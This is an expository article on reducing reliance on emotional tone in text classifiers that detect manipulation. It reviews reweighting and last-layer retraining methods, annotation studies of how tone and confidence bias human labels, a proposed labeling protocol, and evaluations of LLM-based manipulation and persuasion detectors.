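Balancing can help even when annotators caused the link between tone and label. In the earlier example, annotators wrongly labeled 150 of 250 heated honest texts manipulative and labeled the other 100 correctly. A classifier that learned the most common label for such texts would classify them as manipulative. Balancing counts each of the 100 correct labels four times, so they outweigh the wrong ones 400 to 150.

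This works because every error in the example follows tone. If a careless annotator labels a heated, manipulative text as honest, balancing also counts that error four times. The test labels are also unreliable in this case, so a perfect classifier would disagree with 150 of the 400 labels in each common group, and its worst-group accuracy would appear to be only 62.5%.

### Guessing the groups from mistakes

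Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a first classifier's mistakes in place of tone labels during training. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the method as training a classifier in the ordinary way, then training again with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. If the first classifier follows the tone-only rule, it misclassifies exactly the 200 rare texts in the invented set. Counting those texts four times would give the groups equal weight.

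JTT's guess about which texts belong to the worst-served group is less accurate when the first classifier also makes mistakes unrelated to tone. JTT would then put extra weight on mislabeled texts and on texts that are difficult whatever their tone. A first classifier that makes hardly any mistakes is no use either, because it leaves JTT almost nothing to reweight.

JTT also requires choosing how long to train the first classifier and how much extra weight to give the examples it misclassifies. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that JTT, group DRO and last-layer retraining all need group labels for either training or validation. A developer could label the tone of a small validation set and choose the JTT settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on it.

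*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* discusses another method, invariant risk minimization, that doesn't need tone labels. It needs training data from several settings in which the link between the shortcut (here, tone) and the label differs, and it favors patterns that support the same classifier in all of them. A developer could use posts from several platforms, but if the same high share of heated posts were manipulative on every platform, the method would not discourage the classifier from relying on tone.

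### Retraining only the last layer

An ordinary classifier may already represent both content and tone, but give tone too much weight in its last layer, which is a linear classifier. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) tries to correct only that:

1. Train the whole classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Set aside texts that were not part of the first training, and take equal numbers from each group.
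4. Train a new last layer on those texts.

Only the texts set aside need tone labels. In Hill and colleagues' experiments on CivilComments, these texts came from half of the validation set, or about 22,600 comments, while the training set had 269,000.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) also retrains the last layer, but it doesn't use group labels at this stage. It weights each text by exp(−γp), where p is the probability the first classifier gave the correct label, and also adjusts for class size. If γ is 2, a text with p = 0.1 counts about five times as much as one with p = 0.9. The table compares what the methods require.

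| Method | Tone labels for every training text? | Where else tone labels are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Yes | Validation, to choose settings |
| Group balancing | Yes | Validation, to choose settings |
| Class balancing | No | Only to measure worst-group accuracy |
| JTT | No | Validation, to choose settings |
| DFR | No | The texts used to retrain the last layer |
| AFR | No | Only to measure worst-group accuracy, unless the developer tunes γ on it |

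Earlier research had found that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even on unbalanced data, which suggested that the retraining itself removed the shortcut. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training clusters the representations of each class around the majority group, and that fresh data avoids this. Their measurements did not support this explanation, because the clustering was incomplete even after more than three times the usual amount of training.

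A further experiment varied the balance of the data in both stages. The smaller groups ranged from 5% of the size of the larger ones to equal size, while the total amount of data stayed constant. Retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when its data was better balanced than the data from the first stage. When it was less balanced, worst-group accuracy tended to fall. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer led to almost the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole model on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.99. On MultiNLI, the correlation was between 0.74 and 0.87.

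Hill and colleagues conclude that AFR and class-balanced retraining succeed mainly because they balance the groups indirectly. Even so, retraining the last layer needs few group labels, and it avoids the collapse that upsampling and upweighting can cause, because the encoder no longer changes. But it can't supply information that the encoder lacks, so if the encoder has learned to recognize capitals but not false claims, a new last layer won't detect false claims.

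### How much the cheaper methods gain

Last-layer retraining without group labels had mixed results in Hill and colleagues' experiments. On CivilComments, two combinations of class balancing and retraining did better in the worst group than any classifier trained in a single stage, with or without class balancing. On MultiNLI, ordinary training did better in the worst group than every version of retraining. MultiNLI already has equal numbers of each answer, so class balancing can't help there.

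Scores on CivilComments are hard to compare across papers because some papers merge all identities into one yes-or-no feature, as Hill and colleagues do, while others keep them separate. Keeping identities separate creates more, smaller groups, and the worst of many small groups will usually score lower than the worst of four large ones.

A harder version of CivilComments adds an artificial shortcut to the comments. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct a trained classifier without the training data or shortcut labels. The method finds the words that most influence a prediction, then trains a small add-on so that the classifier's representation stays similar when any one of those words is missing. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Text Classification on CivilComments controlled shortcut injection*, lists the following scores for this method and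 older ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.2% | 21.6% |
| JTT | 53.2% | 20.8% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 53.6% | 24.0% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 57.2% | 39.6% |

If these scores are right, JTT and last-layer retraining barely help against a strong shortcut, and the new method still gets most of its worst group wrong. The scores are only weak evidence, since a leaderboard doesn't show how the shortcut was added or how much results vary between runs. The new method also looks for individual words, so it is better suited to a shortcut like "NOW!" than to a sarcastic tone that runs through a whole message.

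### A test with formal and casual writing

The experiment closest to tone is in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, where Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used Llama 2 to rewrite Yelp reviews in formal or casual language. In the training data, the chance that a review was formal rose in equal steps from 0% for one star to 100% for five. One test set had the same pattern and another reversed it. They did the same with short texts labeled neutral, amused, joyful or excited, then repeated both experiments with imitations of Shakespeare and Hemingway in place of formal and casual language.

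They compared ordinary BERT with AFR, the version of last-layer retraining that gives more weight to texts the first classifier got wrong. The table gives F1 scores on the test set with the same pattern as the training data, then on the test set with that pattern reversed.

| Style and task | Ordinary BERT | BERT with AFR |
|---|---|---|
| Formality, star ratings | 61.2 → 39.7 | 60.4 → 40.5 |
| Formality, emotions | 80.5 → 31.3 | 79.2 → 30.2 |
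| Author, star ratings | 60.5 → 27.1 | 59.8 → 28.2 |
| Author, emotions | 64.2 → 19.2 | 61.6 → 19.0 |

AFR made almost no difference, scoring within about one point of ordinary BERT on the reversed sets. The design of the experiment probably explains much of this. AFR works by giving more weight to rare texts, but every five-star training review was formal and every one-star review was casual, so there were no casual five-star or formal one-star reviews to give more weight to.

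The same could happen with manipulation data if the developer found no examples of calm manipulation. They would then have to collect some, or create them by rewriting other examples of manipulation in a calm tone, before any of these methods could help.

The choice of model sometimes affected results more than AFR did. On the formality test with star ratings, the score of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters fell only from 64.8 to 61.8. But the score of Llama 3, a newer model of similar size, fell from 64.6 to 39.5, so a developer can't assume that newer models ignore style. The rewrites may also have changed the correct label for some texts. For example, a formal version of an excited message may no longer sound excited. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for middling reviews.

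### What changes when the groups depend on tone

CivilComments and MultiNLI provide little direct evidence about tone, because their groups depend on identity mentions and negation words. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) finds that identity mentions raise toxicity classifiers' false-positive rates by a factor of up to 3.6 on news comments. But tone is harder to label than these features, because whether a message is heated is often a matter of opinion. It is usually clear whether a comment mentions a religion, and a program can find "never" by searching for it.

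Classifiers trained on CivilComments may also use tone, even when no one has defined it as a group. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, found ten features that BERT and RoBERTa relied on, including interjections such as "wow." Interjections alone did not change BERT's predictions, but they contributed in combination with other features. Balancing the comments by identity would not remove any link between interjections and toxicity unless interjections happened to be related to identity.

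It could even make that link more influential. *Peel, Don't Whack* describes earlier research in which suppressing one shortcut made a model rely more on another. A classifier that can no longer rely on heated tone might use certainty instead, for example by flagging every message that says "definitely."

Adding groups for certainty quickly increases the total number of groups. Two levels of affect, two of certainty and two labels make eight groups. With five levels each of affect and certainty, there are 50 groups, or an average of 20 texts per group in a set of 1,000. Rare groups would have fewer, which makes them easy to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO with 64 groups in supplementary experiments and report that it can still do well when the groups are imperfect, but their datasets were much larger.

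Using only two levels of tone can hide a correlation between tone and label within a level. Suppose a developer has balanced the heated texts, with 200 manipulative and 200 honest ones. If 160 of the manipulative texts are furious and 40 are mildly annoyed, while 40 of the honest texts are furious and 160 are mildly annoyed, the degree of heat still predicts the label 80% of the time. Group DRO would treat all the heated manipulative texts as one group and could miss that the classifier does badly on the mildly annoyed ones.

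Few developers will label the tone of every text by hand. They will probably use a tone classifier, and its mistakes will do the most damage in the rare groups. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time for every type of text in the invented set. It correctly marks 90 of the 100 calm manipulative texts as calm, but also marks 40 of the 400 heated manipulative texts as calm. The group labelled calm and manipulative then has 130 texts, and 31% of them are heated.

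If the developer balances the data using these labels, the tone-only rule still scores 64% on the balanced data, compared with 50% if the tone labels were correct. With a tone classifier that is right 80% of the time, the rule scores 72%, so balancing removes just over a quarter of the rule's advantage over guessing.

The tone classifier's mistakes also distort the test results. The tone-only rule's true worst-group accuracy is 0%, but it would appear to be 31% with the 90% accurate tone labels. This is because the rule correctly flags the heated texts that the tone classifier put in the wrong group. A developer can avoid this by having people label the tone of the test texts, which is much less work than labeling the whole training set.

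*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (2026) presents a method that may avoid the need for tone labels. The method uses a plain-language description of an unwanted feature to remove that feature from the representation. The paper reports that worst-group accuracy on CivilComments improved by more than 20% over ordinary training. A developer could try the description "an angry, emphatic tone", but as with other forms of concept erasure, this could remove useful evidence when anger is part of the manipulation.

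## Annotation studies of how tone affects human labels

The training methods described so far assume that most labels are right. If annotators call a message manipulative because it is heated, a classifier that learns tone is fitting its labels correctly. In the earlier example of mislabeled texts, balancing could still help because annotators labeled 100 of the 250 heated honest texts correctly. If they had labeled every heated text manipulative and every calm text honest, there would have been no heated texts labeled "honest" to weight more heavily.

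Changing the training loss doesn't tell the classifier which labels are wrong. Imagine two developers with the same labeled texts, one who wants heated wording to count as manipulation and one who doesn't. A training method that uses only the texts and labels gives both developers the same classifier, so at least one of them gets the wrong one. The second developer has to add information, either by correcting labels or by making an assumption about where annotators went wrong. Test labels from the same annotators would hide the problem, since the tone-only rule would score 100% on them. (Where the definition itself includes wording, as with loaded language, labels that follow tone are correct.)

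### Emotion and confidence can hide faults

In the fallacy study described earlier, Chen and colleagues started with 200 fallacious arguments, 40 for each of five types of fallacy. Language models wrote four emotional versions of each argument by adding loaded words, a vivid image or a personal story. Three people read each of the 1,000 arguments and chose one of the five fallacies or "none."

The annotators' F1 score, averaged over the categories, was 0.563 on the original arguments. On the emotional versions it ranged from 0.380 to 0.533, depending on the model and the kind of framing. The average relative drop was 14.5%. The share of arguments that annotators called fallacious fell from about 91% to about 86%.

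Length does not seem to explain the drop, because people did better on versions with more added words. Loaded words add the least text but caused the largest drop for three of the four models. Chen and colleagues suggest that an added story or image leaves the faulty argument intact, whereas loaded words are scattered through it. Loaded words are also the closest of the three to a pure change of tone.

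The kind of emotion may matter too. Annotators named the emotion they felt most strongly, and their F1 was 0.283 when they felt fear, 0.337 for sadness, 0.437 for no emotion, 0.501 for anger and 0.528 for enjoyment. Compared with no emotion, the difference was statistically significant for fear but not for enjoyment. These are correlations, so the frightening arguments may have been harder to label. A developer who treats all emotional texts as one group could miss a labeling problem specific to fear.

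All the original arguments were fallacious, so the study can't show whether emotional wording leads people to see fallacies in sound arguments. It also can't show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones or just more likely to answer "none."

Confident wording can also hide errors from annotators. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, using hidden instructions to make some of the texts assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers then marked whether each text contained types of error such as false statements or misrepresentations of the user's request. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

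Crowdworkers missed some false statements and misrepresentations, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But if the result carries over to manipulation, annotators will tend to accept a claim like "The 150-dollar voucher is the only compensation left" because it sounds certain.

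A separate group rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. Better answers might also sound more assertive, which could explain some of the correlation.

### The same dialogues as text and as speech

Annotators who read a film script have to imagine how the characters sound. In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) turned dialogues from MentalManip into audio to see whether people judge them differently when they hear them. To make the new dataset, SpeechMentalManip, a program gave each character one of six synthetic voices, generated every line separately and joined the lines with short pauses. The words stayed the same, so any difference in judgment should come from the voices.

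When people relabeled a sample of the dialogues, they agreed less about the audio than about the text, so hearing a voice evidently did not settle whether a speaker was being manipulative. However, the dialogues came from the part of MentalManip on which all three original annotators had agreed, so some new disagreement was likely in either format. Lower agreement also doesn't show whether the voices made people more or less suspicious. The synthetic voices may also have stressed words that an actor who knew the scene would not.

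The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio. It correctly classified 34.8% of 250 manipulative clips and 82.2% of 90 non-manipulative ones. Among the manipulative clips it caught, it labeled the tactic as intimidation in 49.4%, although intimidation makes up about 14% of the tactic labels in the source data. Chen, Liang and colleagues suspect the model relied on vocal features such as loudness and sternness. It may therefore have missed tactics like rationalization, which depend more on what the speaker says.

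They chose this model because two others, SALMONN and Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised too many false alarms in early trials, often in response to cues such as an agitated voice. The low detection rate therefore partly results from that choice. The text results they use for comparison also come from other models, so the experiment isolates the effect of speech less well for models than for people.

### What changed instructions achieve

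Annotators labeling toxicity can judge a message too harshly because of how it is said. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that in two widely used datasets, tweets with more signs of African American English (AAE) were more likely to be labeled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" (0.35). A classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly labeled 46.3% of harmless AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of harmless tweets in white-aligned English. Like tone, dialect affects how a message sounds without necessarily changing what it claims.

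They then tested whether different instructions would change the labels. Crowdworkers judged 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers for each. Each tweet received five judgments per condition. The control group got ordinary instructions. The dialect group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and got instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The race group got instructions to consider the author's likely racial background. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

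| Instructions | Could offend anyone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

When "maybe" counts as half a "yes," the average answer for "could offend anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of instruction. Only the race instructions significantly changed the answers for "offends me."

These results show that instructions can change labels, but not that the new labels are more accurate, because the experiment had no independent standard of offensiveness. Some workers may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced. The instructions also gave workers context about the author, whereas "disregard the tone" only tells annotators what to leave out. A closer equivalent for manipulation might be to tell annotators, "People often write in capitals when they are worried about someone."

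The level of detail in the instructions seems to matter a great deal. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own opinions, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a rule. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

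| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking annotators to apply a rule made no difference when they had only a short definition. They disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their opinions, which suggests that they relied on their own views. A single sentence telling annotators to ignore tone could fail in the same way.

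High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right, though. Annotators told to label every message in capitals as manipulative would agree almost perfectly. Röttger and colleagues also warn that guidelines can discourage subjective judgment but not eliminate it, since no set of rules covers every case.

### Relabeling compared with automated debiasing

If annotators' labels are biased, a developer can correct them or try to keep the classifier from learning the bias. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on a dataset of 86,000 tweets.

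Their debiased training uses two models. One is trained only on the unwanted cue, such as the tweet's dialect, and the main model learns what that cue does not explain. They also tried two filters that each keep only a third of the data. The first, AFLite, discards tweets that simple classifiers label correctly. The second keeps tweets for which a classifier had low confidence in the recorded label throughout training.

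To correct toxicity labels on tweets in African American English (AAE), researchers had GPT-3 rewrite the tweets in white-aligned English. They changed a label from "toxic" to "non-toxic" if a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, which relabeled 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average. In one example, GPT-3 replaced a swear word in an enthusiastic request for retweets and cut four exclamation marks to one, so the rewrite changed tone as well as dialect.

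The table shows how often each classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets. The last column uses a separate set of tweets, whose authors had reported their race, and shows how much more often each classifier flagged tweets by African American authors than tweets by white authors.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets flagged | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| Debiased for dialect | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
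| AFLite filter | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| Low-confidence filter | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

Correcting the labels gave the best result on both measures, even though the corrections were automatic and about one in six may have been wrong. But the corrections only changed AAE tweets from toxic to non-toxic, so the classifier was almost bound to flag fewer of them. It may also have missed some toxic tweets, which neither measure would show. The gap between the two groups of authors measures bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often, as the researchers assume.

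In an experiment closer to tone, Zhou and colleagues used debiased training to reduce the influence of swear words. The share of harmless tweets with swear words that the classifier flagged fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 89.7%. The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm, because some of the test labels appear to be wrong for the same reason as the training labels. For example, annotators had labeled a tweet toxic in which someone joked about being so annoying "I even piss myself off," so a classifier that correctly passes this tweet is marked wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore caution that scores on the original test labels are not fully reliable.

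A developer who suspects that tone has affected the labels should therefore correct the test set first. It is usually much smaller than the training set, and the developer needs corrected test labels to tell which remedy has worked.

### A labeling protocol for manipulation

These studies suggest a way to label manipulation that reduces the influence of tone without ignoring tone altogether:

1. The developer writes detailed guidelines with examples of calm manipulation and heated honesty. Annotators also get the facts they need, such as the airline's actual offers.
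2. The annotator reads a neutral paraphrase of the message and answers three questions. Does it state or imply anything false or unsupported? Does it leave out anything that would probably change the reader's decision? What does the sender want, and does the message hide it?
3. The annotator reads the original and corrects any answer that the paraphrase got wrong. A fourth question is about pressure. Does the message make it hard to refuse or to stop and think, in a way that the facts don't justify?
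4. For each problem, the annotator marks the words responsible or names the missing fact.
5. A fixed rule turns the answers into a label, so that the label does not depend on an overall impression.
6. For a sample of messages, different annotators label a heated and a calm version, and the developer compares their answers.

Annotators should give the same answers about claims and omissions for both versions of the voucher message, because both make the same false claims and omit the refund. They should find no problems with "STOP! Don't take that voucher!", since the refund and its Friday deadline are real. They should mark "How DARE you ask me that again?!" as pressure, even though it contains no false claim. "GET OUT NOW! There's a gas leak on your floor!" also pushes the reader to act at once, but this is justified if the leak is real.

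The passages annotators mark help a reviewer find answers that depend on tone. If an annotator reports a false claim but marks only "NOW!", the answer probably belongs in the pressure category. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes a related step, in which annotators record which guideline they applied to each text. A reviewer could then see whether a disputed label comes from an unclear rule or from an annotator who ignored a clear one.

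MentalManip already has some of these features. Wang and colleagues asked separate questions about whether a dialogue was manipulative, which techniques it used, whether there was a victim and which vulnerabilities the speaker exploited. Annotators could also highlight manipulative passages. But the overall verdict came first, so it could influence the later answers. Some of the questions were also harder to agree on than others. Among dialogues that all three annotators called manipulative, at least two chose the same technique in about 87%, but at least two chose the same vulnerability in only about 30%. (Annotators answered the question about vulnerabilities only if they thought there was a victim.)

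Asking annotators separate questions doesn't always stop one judgment from affecting another. Hosking and colleagues asked about each type of error individually, but assertive wording still led crowdworkers to miss factual errors. The researchers also showed some workers an answer to a different request from the one on the screen. These workers rated the answer as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the workers' other ratings. This is a reason to show the neutral paraphrase first and to ask about claims before asking about pressure.

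*Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (2024) tests whether asking about intent helps a language model detect manipulation. The model summarizes what each speaker in a MentalManip dialogue wants, then uses the summaries to decide whether the dialogue is manipulative. Chen, Liang and colleagues describe the gains as small. The same step might help human annotators more or less than it helps a model.

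The table lists the closest evidence for each part of the protocol.

| Part of the protocol | Closest evidence | Task | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed guidelines | Röttger and colleagues | Hate speech | Whether the agreed labels are correct |
| Information that puts tone in context | Sap and colleagues | Offensive tweets | Whether it works for tone as well as dialect |
| Separate questions | Hosking and colleagues | Errors in model answers | How to stop one answer from influencing another |
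| Neutral paraphrase | Zhou and colleagues | Toxic tweets | Whether it helps human annotators, since a classifier judged the rewrites |
| Marked passages | Wang and colleagues | Manipulation | Whether marking passages changes the labels |
| Comparison of tone pairs | Chen and colleagues | Fallacies | Whether tone causes false alarms on sound messages |

Most of this evidence comes from other tasks, and none of these studies tested the protocol's parts together. The protocol is reasonable but unproven, so a developer should try it on a small set of messages before paying for thousands of labels.

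The neutral paraphrase is probably the riskiest part. A language model may turn "is" into "allegedly is," as GPT-3.5 did in the fake-news experiments, and the annotator would then judge a weaker claim. Reading the original afterward gives the annotator a chance to notice. If the annotator then changes an answer about claims, either the paraphrase altered the meaning or the tone swayed the annotator, and a reviewer can compare the two texts to tell which.

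### Checking labels with tone pairs

The comparison in the last step needs a baseline, because annotators disagree even about identical texts. Suppose one group labels the heated versions of 200 messages and another labels the calm versions, and their answers about false claims differ for 36 messages, or 18%. If two similar groups who read the same version differ on 12%, the change of tone accounts for only about six percentage points.

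The direction of the differences matters too. Suppose annotators report a false claim in 52% of the heated versions and 40% of the calm ones. If the claims are the same, a heated tone is making annotators more suspicious, or a calm one is making them less so. With 200 messages in each version and independent answers, this 12-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though a five-point gap easily could be.

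Even a gap of zero doesn't prove tone has no effect, because opposite effects on different messages can cancel out, as they can in a classifier's scores. The share of messages with different answers would still reveal these effects if it were clearly above the baseline.

The developer should expect answers about claims and omissions to match across versions, but answers about pressure may differ because a calm version may really put less pressure on the reader.

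### Whether content-focused labels miss emotional manipulation

Telling annotators to look past tone may hide manipulation that works through emotion. This is a serious problem if the protocol asks only about claims, omissions and intent, because annotators could find nothing wrong with "How DARE you ask me that again?!", and the classifier would learn that such messages are honest. The error would be hard to notice because the annotators would have followed their instructions and would probably agree with one another.

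The question about pressure largely answers this objection, provided that the developer keeps its answers separate from the others. A classifier can have one output for false or missing information and another for pressure. The developer can then train the first to ignore tone, using rewrites or a penalty, and let the second use tone. SheepDog also uses content-based reasons, but it trains a single verdict to ignore tone. Merging all the answers into one "manipulative" label would bring the problem back.

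Annotators asked about pressure might still say "yes" to any message with capitals, including the gas-leak warning, which would recreate the original bias in their answers to this question. They may also overlook quiet pressure, such as "I'll manage on my own, as I did last Christmas." The guidelines need examples of both mistakes, and annotators need enough of the conversation to judge whether the pressure is justified.

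## Tests of manipulation detectors and LLM judges

Researchers have tried the four remedies mostly on film reviews, fake news and toxic comments, so it is unclear how much the results apply to manipulation detectors. A few studies test these detectors directly, but most use test sets in which each message has only one tone, so they report error rates but not flip rates. Readers can only infer the role of tone from the kinds of mistakes the detectors make.

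### False alarms on film dialogue

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran some of the first tests of LLMs as manipulation detectors, using the 4,000 film dialogues in MentalManip. All three annotators had agreed that 899 were not manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 312 of those (35%) as manipulative, Llama-2-13B labeled 879, and Llama-2-7B labeled 895.

While trying out ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers noticed that both tended to mistake general toxicity, such as profanity, for manipulation. A detector that relies on tone would probably make this error, but the observation didn't come from a controlled test, which would remove the swearing from the flagged dialogues and check whether the verdicts changed. The Llama results are weak evidence about tone, because a model that flags nearly everything isn't responding to any particular cue.

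Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on seven datasets about hate speech, offensive language, stress, depression and similar problems, then tested them on manipulation. This brought no notable improvement over prompting. The table shows false alarms and missed manipulation separately for the test dialogues on which all three annotators agreed. The false-alarm rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and recall.

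| Model | Manipulative dialogues missed | Non-manipulative dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 32% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, three examples | 21% | 43% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on hate speech (ToxiGen) | Under 1% | 97% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned on MentalManip | 17% | 38% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MentalManip | 10% | 54% |

Giving GPT-4 Turbo three examples raised its accuracy from 65.7% to 72.4%, but all of the gain came from catching more manipulation. False alarms became slightly more common, perhaps because two of the three examples were manipulative. Even the models fine-tuned on MentalManip flagged 38% and 54% of the harmless dialogues. Tone probably doesn't explain all of these false alarms. About 69% of the dialogues are manipulative, so answering "manipulative" when a dialogue is unclear tends to raise accuracy. Calling every dialogue manipulative would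 have scored about 69%, higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 65.7% without examples.

The models also had to name the techniques in each dialogue. GPT-4 Turbo found only 26% of the cases of "brandishing anger," its lowest rate for any of the 11 techniques, although this technique depends most on tone. It found 86% of the cases of intimidation, but fewer than half of the dialogues it labeled as intimidation actually contained it. It may have noticed the anger and called it intimidation. So a detector that raises false alarms over swearing may still be bad at recognizing manipulation that works through anger.

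Two later prompting methods try to make models reason more about what the speakers are doing. Intent-aware prompting, which has the model summarize each speaker's aims first, reportedly led to substantially fewer missed cases. SELF-PERCEPT, which uses a form of introspection, reportedly improved detection on dialogues from reality television. Neither result shows that tone errors became rarer. Evidence of that would be fewer false alarms on heated but honest dialogues, or verdicts that stay the same when the tone changes. The GPT-4 Turbo results show that a detector can improve overall without reducing false alarms.

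### Subtle and intensified persuasion

The closest thing to a direct test of tone is Persuaficial, a benchmark from *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026). It started with news paragraphs, posts on X by diplomats and authorities, and arguments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. People had labeled each text as persuasive or not. Four language models then rewrote the persuasive texts in several ways, including a plain paraphrase, a version with subtler persuasion and a version with stronger persuasion. For all three, the models were told to keep the content and meaning the same.

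The same four models served as detectors, with no training examples. These are their F1 scores on the English news paragraphs, averaged over the models that wrote the new versions.

| Detector | Human originals | Paraphrases | Subtle rewrites | Intensified rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.701 | 0.403 | 0.815 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.721 | 0.458 | 0.811 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.645 | 0.821 |
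| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.652 | 0.795 |

Across all three English sources, F1 fell by a relative 20.4% for subtle rewrites and rose by 5.3% for intensified ones. It fell by only 0.7% for paraphrases, so the use of a language model to write the text does not alone explain the drop for subtle rewrites. Results in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian followed the same pattern.

The drop in F1 understates how many more persuasive texts the detectors missed after the rewrite. Only the persuasive texts were rewritten, so false alarms on the other texts should have stayed the same. If so, the F1 scores imply that GPT-4.1 Mini caught fewer than half as many persuasive news paragraphs after the subtle rewrite as before it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash caught about 20% fewer.

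The Reddit results look more stable because the four detectors did no better on the original Reddit arguments than a rule that calls every text persuasive. That rule ignores tone, and it gets an F1 of 0.667 because half of the texts in each test are persuasive. The four detectors scored between 0.623 and 0.667.

It is unclear how much of the drop is due to tone. The instruction for subtle rewrites was to make the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect," so the rewrites were meant to evade detection as well as sound calmer. A linguistic analysis found that the subtle versions used "might" more often than the originals and contained more plain statements. Adding "might" affects certainty and can weaken a claim as well as soften its tone. The intensified versions contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "worst," which can also change what a text claims.

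Two annotators examined 400 of the generated English texts and agreed that 88.2% were faithful to the content, persuasive and in line with the instruction. They agreed that 97.7% met the criteria about persuasion, and most of the failures on the other criteria were minor factual deviations. So the detectors mostly missed persuasion that people could still recognize, at least when they were looking for it.

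Modzelewski and colleagues did not rewrite non-persuasive texts in a heated tone, so their benchmark shows that subtle wording makes persuasion harder to detect, but not whether heated wording causes false alarms. Persuasion is also a broader category than manipulation. For example, "You can claim a 420-dollar refund until Friday, which is worth more than the voucher" is calm persuasion, and a manipulation classifier should not flag it.

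### A detector that uses emotion on purpose

*ExTax* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a disinformation detector rely more on emotion, rather than less. The detector receives 17 features that describe how a text tries to influence its reader. Six are persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation. Five are emotions (fear, anger, hope, anxiety and sadness), and six are roles that a story assigns to people or institutions, such as aggressor or victim.

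Four language models vote on whether each feature is present in each training text. If they disagree, the method moves the target closer to 0.5, so that the detector doesn't learn a doubtful label as if it were certain. The detector then predicts the 17 features from RoBERTa's representation of the text, and combines those predictions with the text itself to decide whether the text is disinformation.

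ExTax reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.846 over five datasets, compared with 0.814 for RoBERTa alone. It scored 0.955 on social media posts but 0.797 on articles, where a method that prompts a language model to reason about persuasion scored 0.844.

These results don't show that emotion was responsible for the gain, because the reported ablations never remove the five emotions while keeping the other 12 features. They do show that performance depends heavily on the number of extra learned vectors that accompany the features. Macro F1 was 0.754 with one vector, 0.864 with two and 0.842 with three, the number used in the final system. The gap between one vector and two is more than three times ExTax's lead over RoBERTa, though each score comes from a single run.

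Even if emotion does help detection, that wouldn't count against training classifiers to ignore it, because ExTax's test data may contain the same link between emotion and label as its training data. Luo and colleagues found that anger and fear were more common in disinformation than in real news. A detector can benefit from that link whether it reflects how disinformation works or only how people collected these datasets. Separating these explanations would require rewriting the disinformation calmly and the real news angrily, as Wu, Guo and Hooi did in their tests of fake-news detectors. Their SheepDog method, which trains a detector to ignore tone, also improved accuracy on unaltered articles. Better scores on ordinary test sets could therefore come from either using emotion or ignoring tone.

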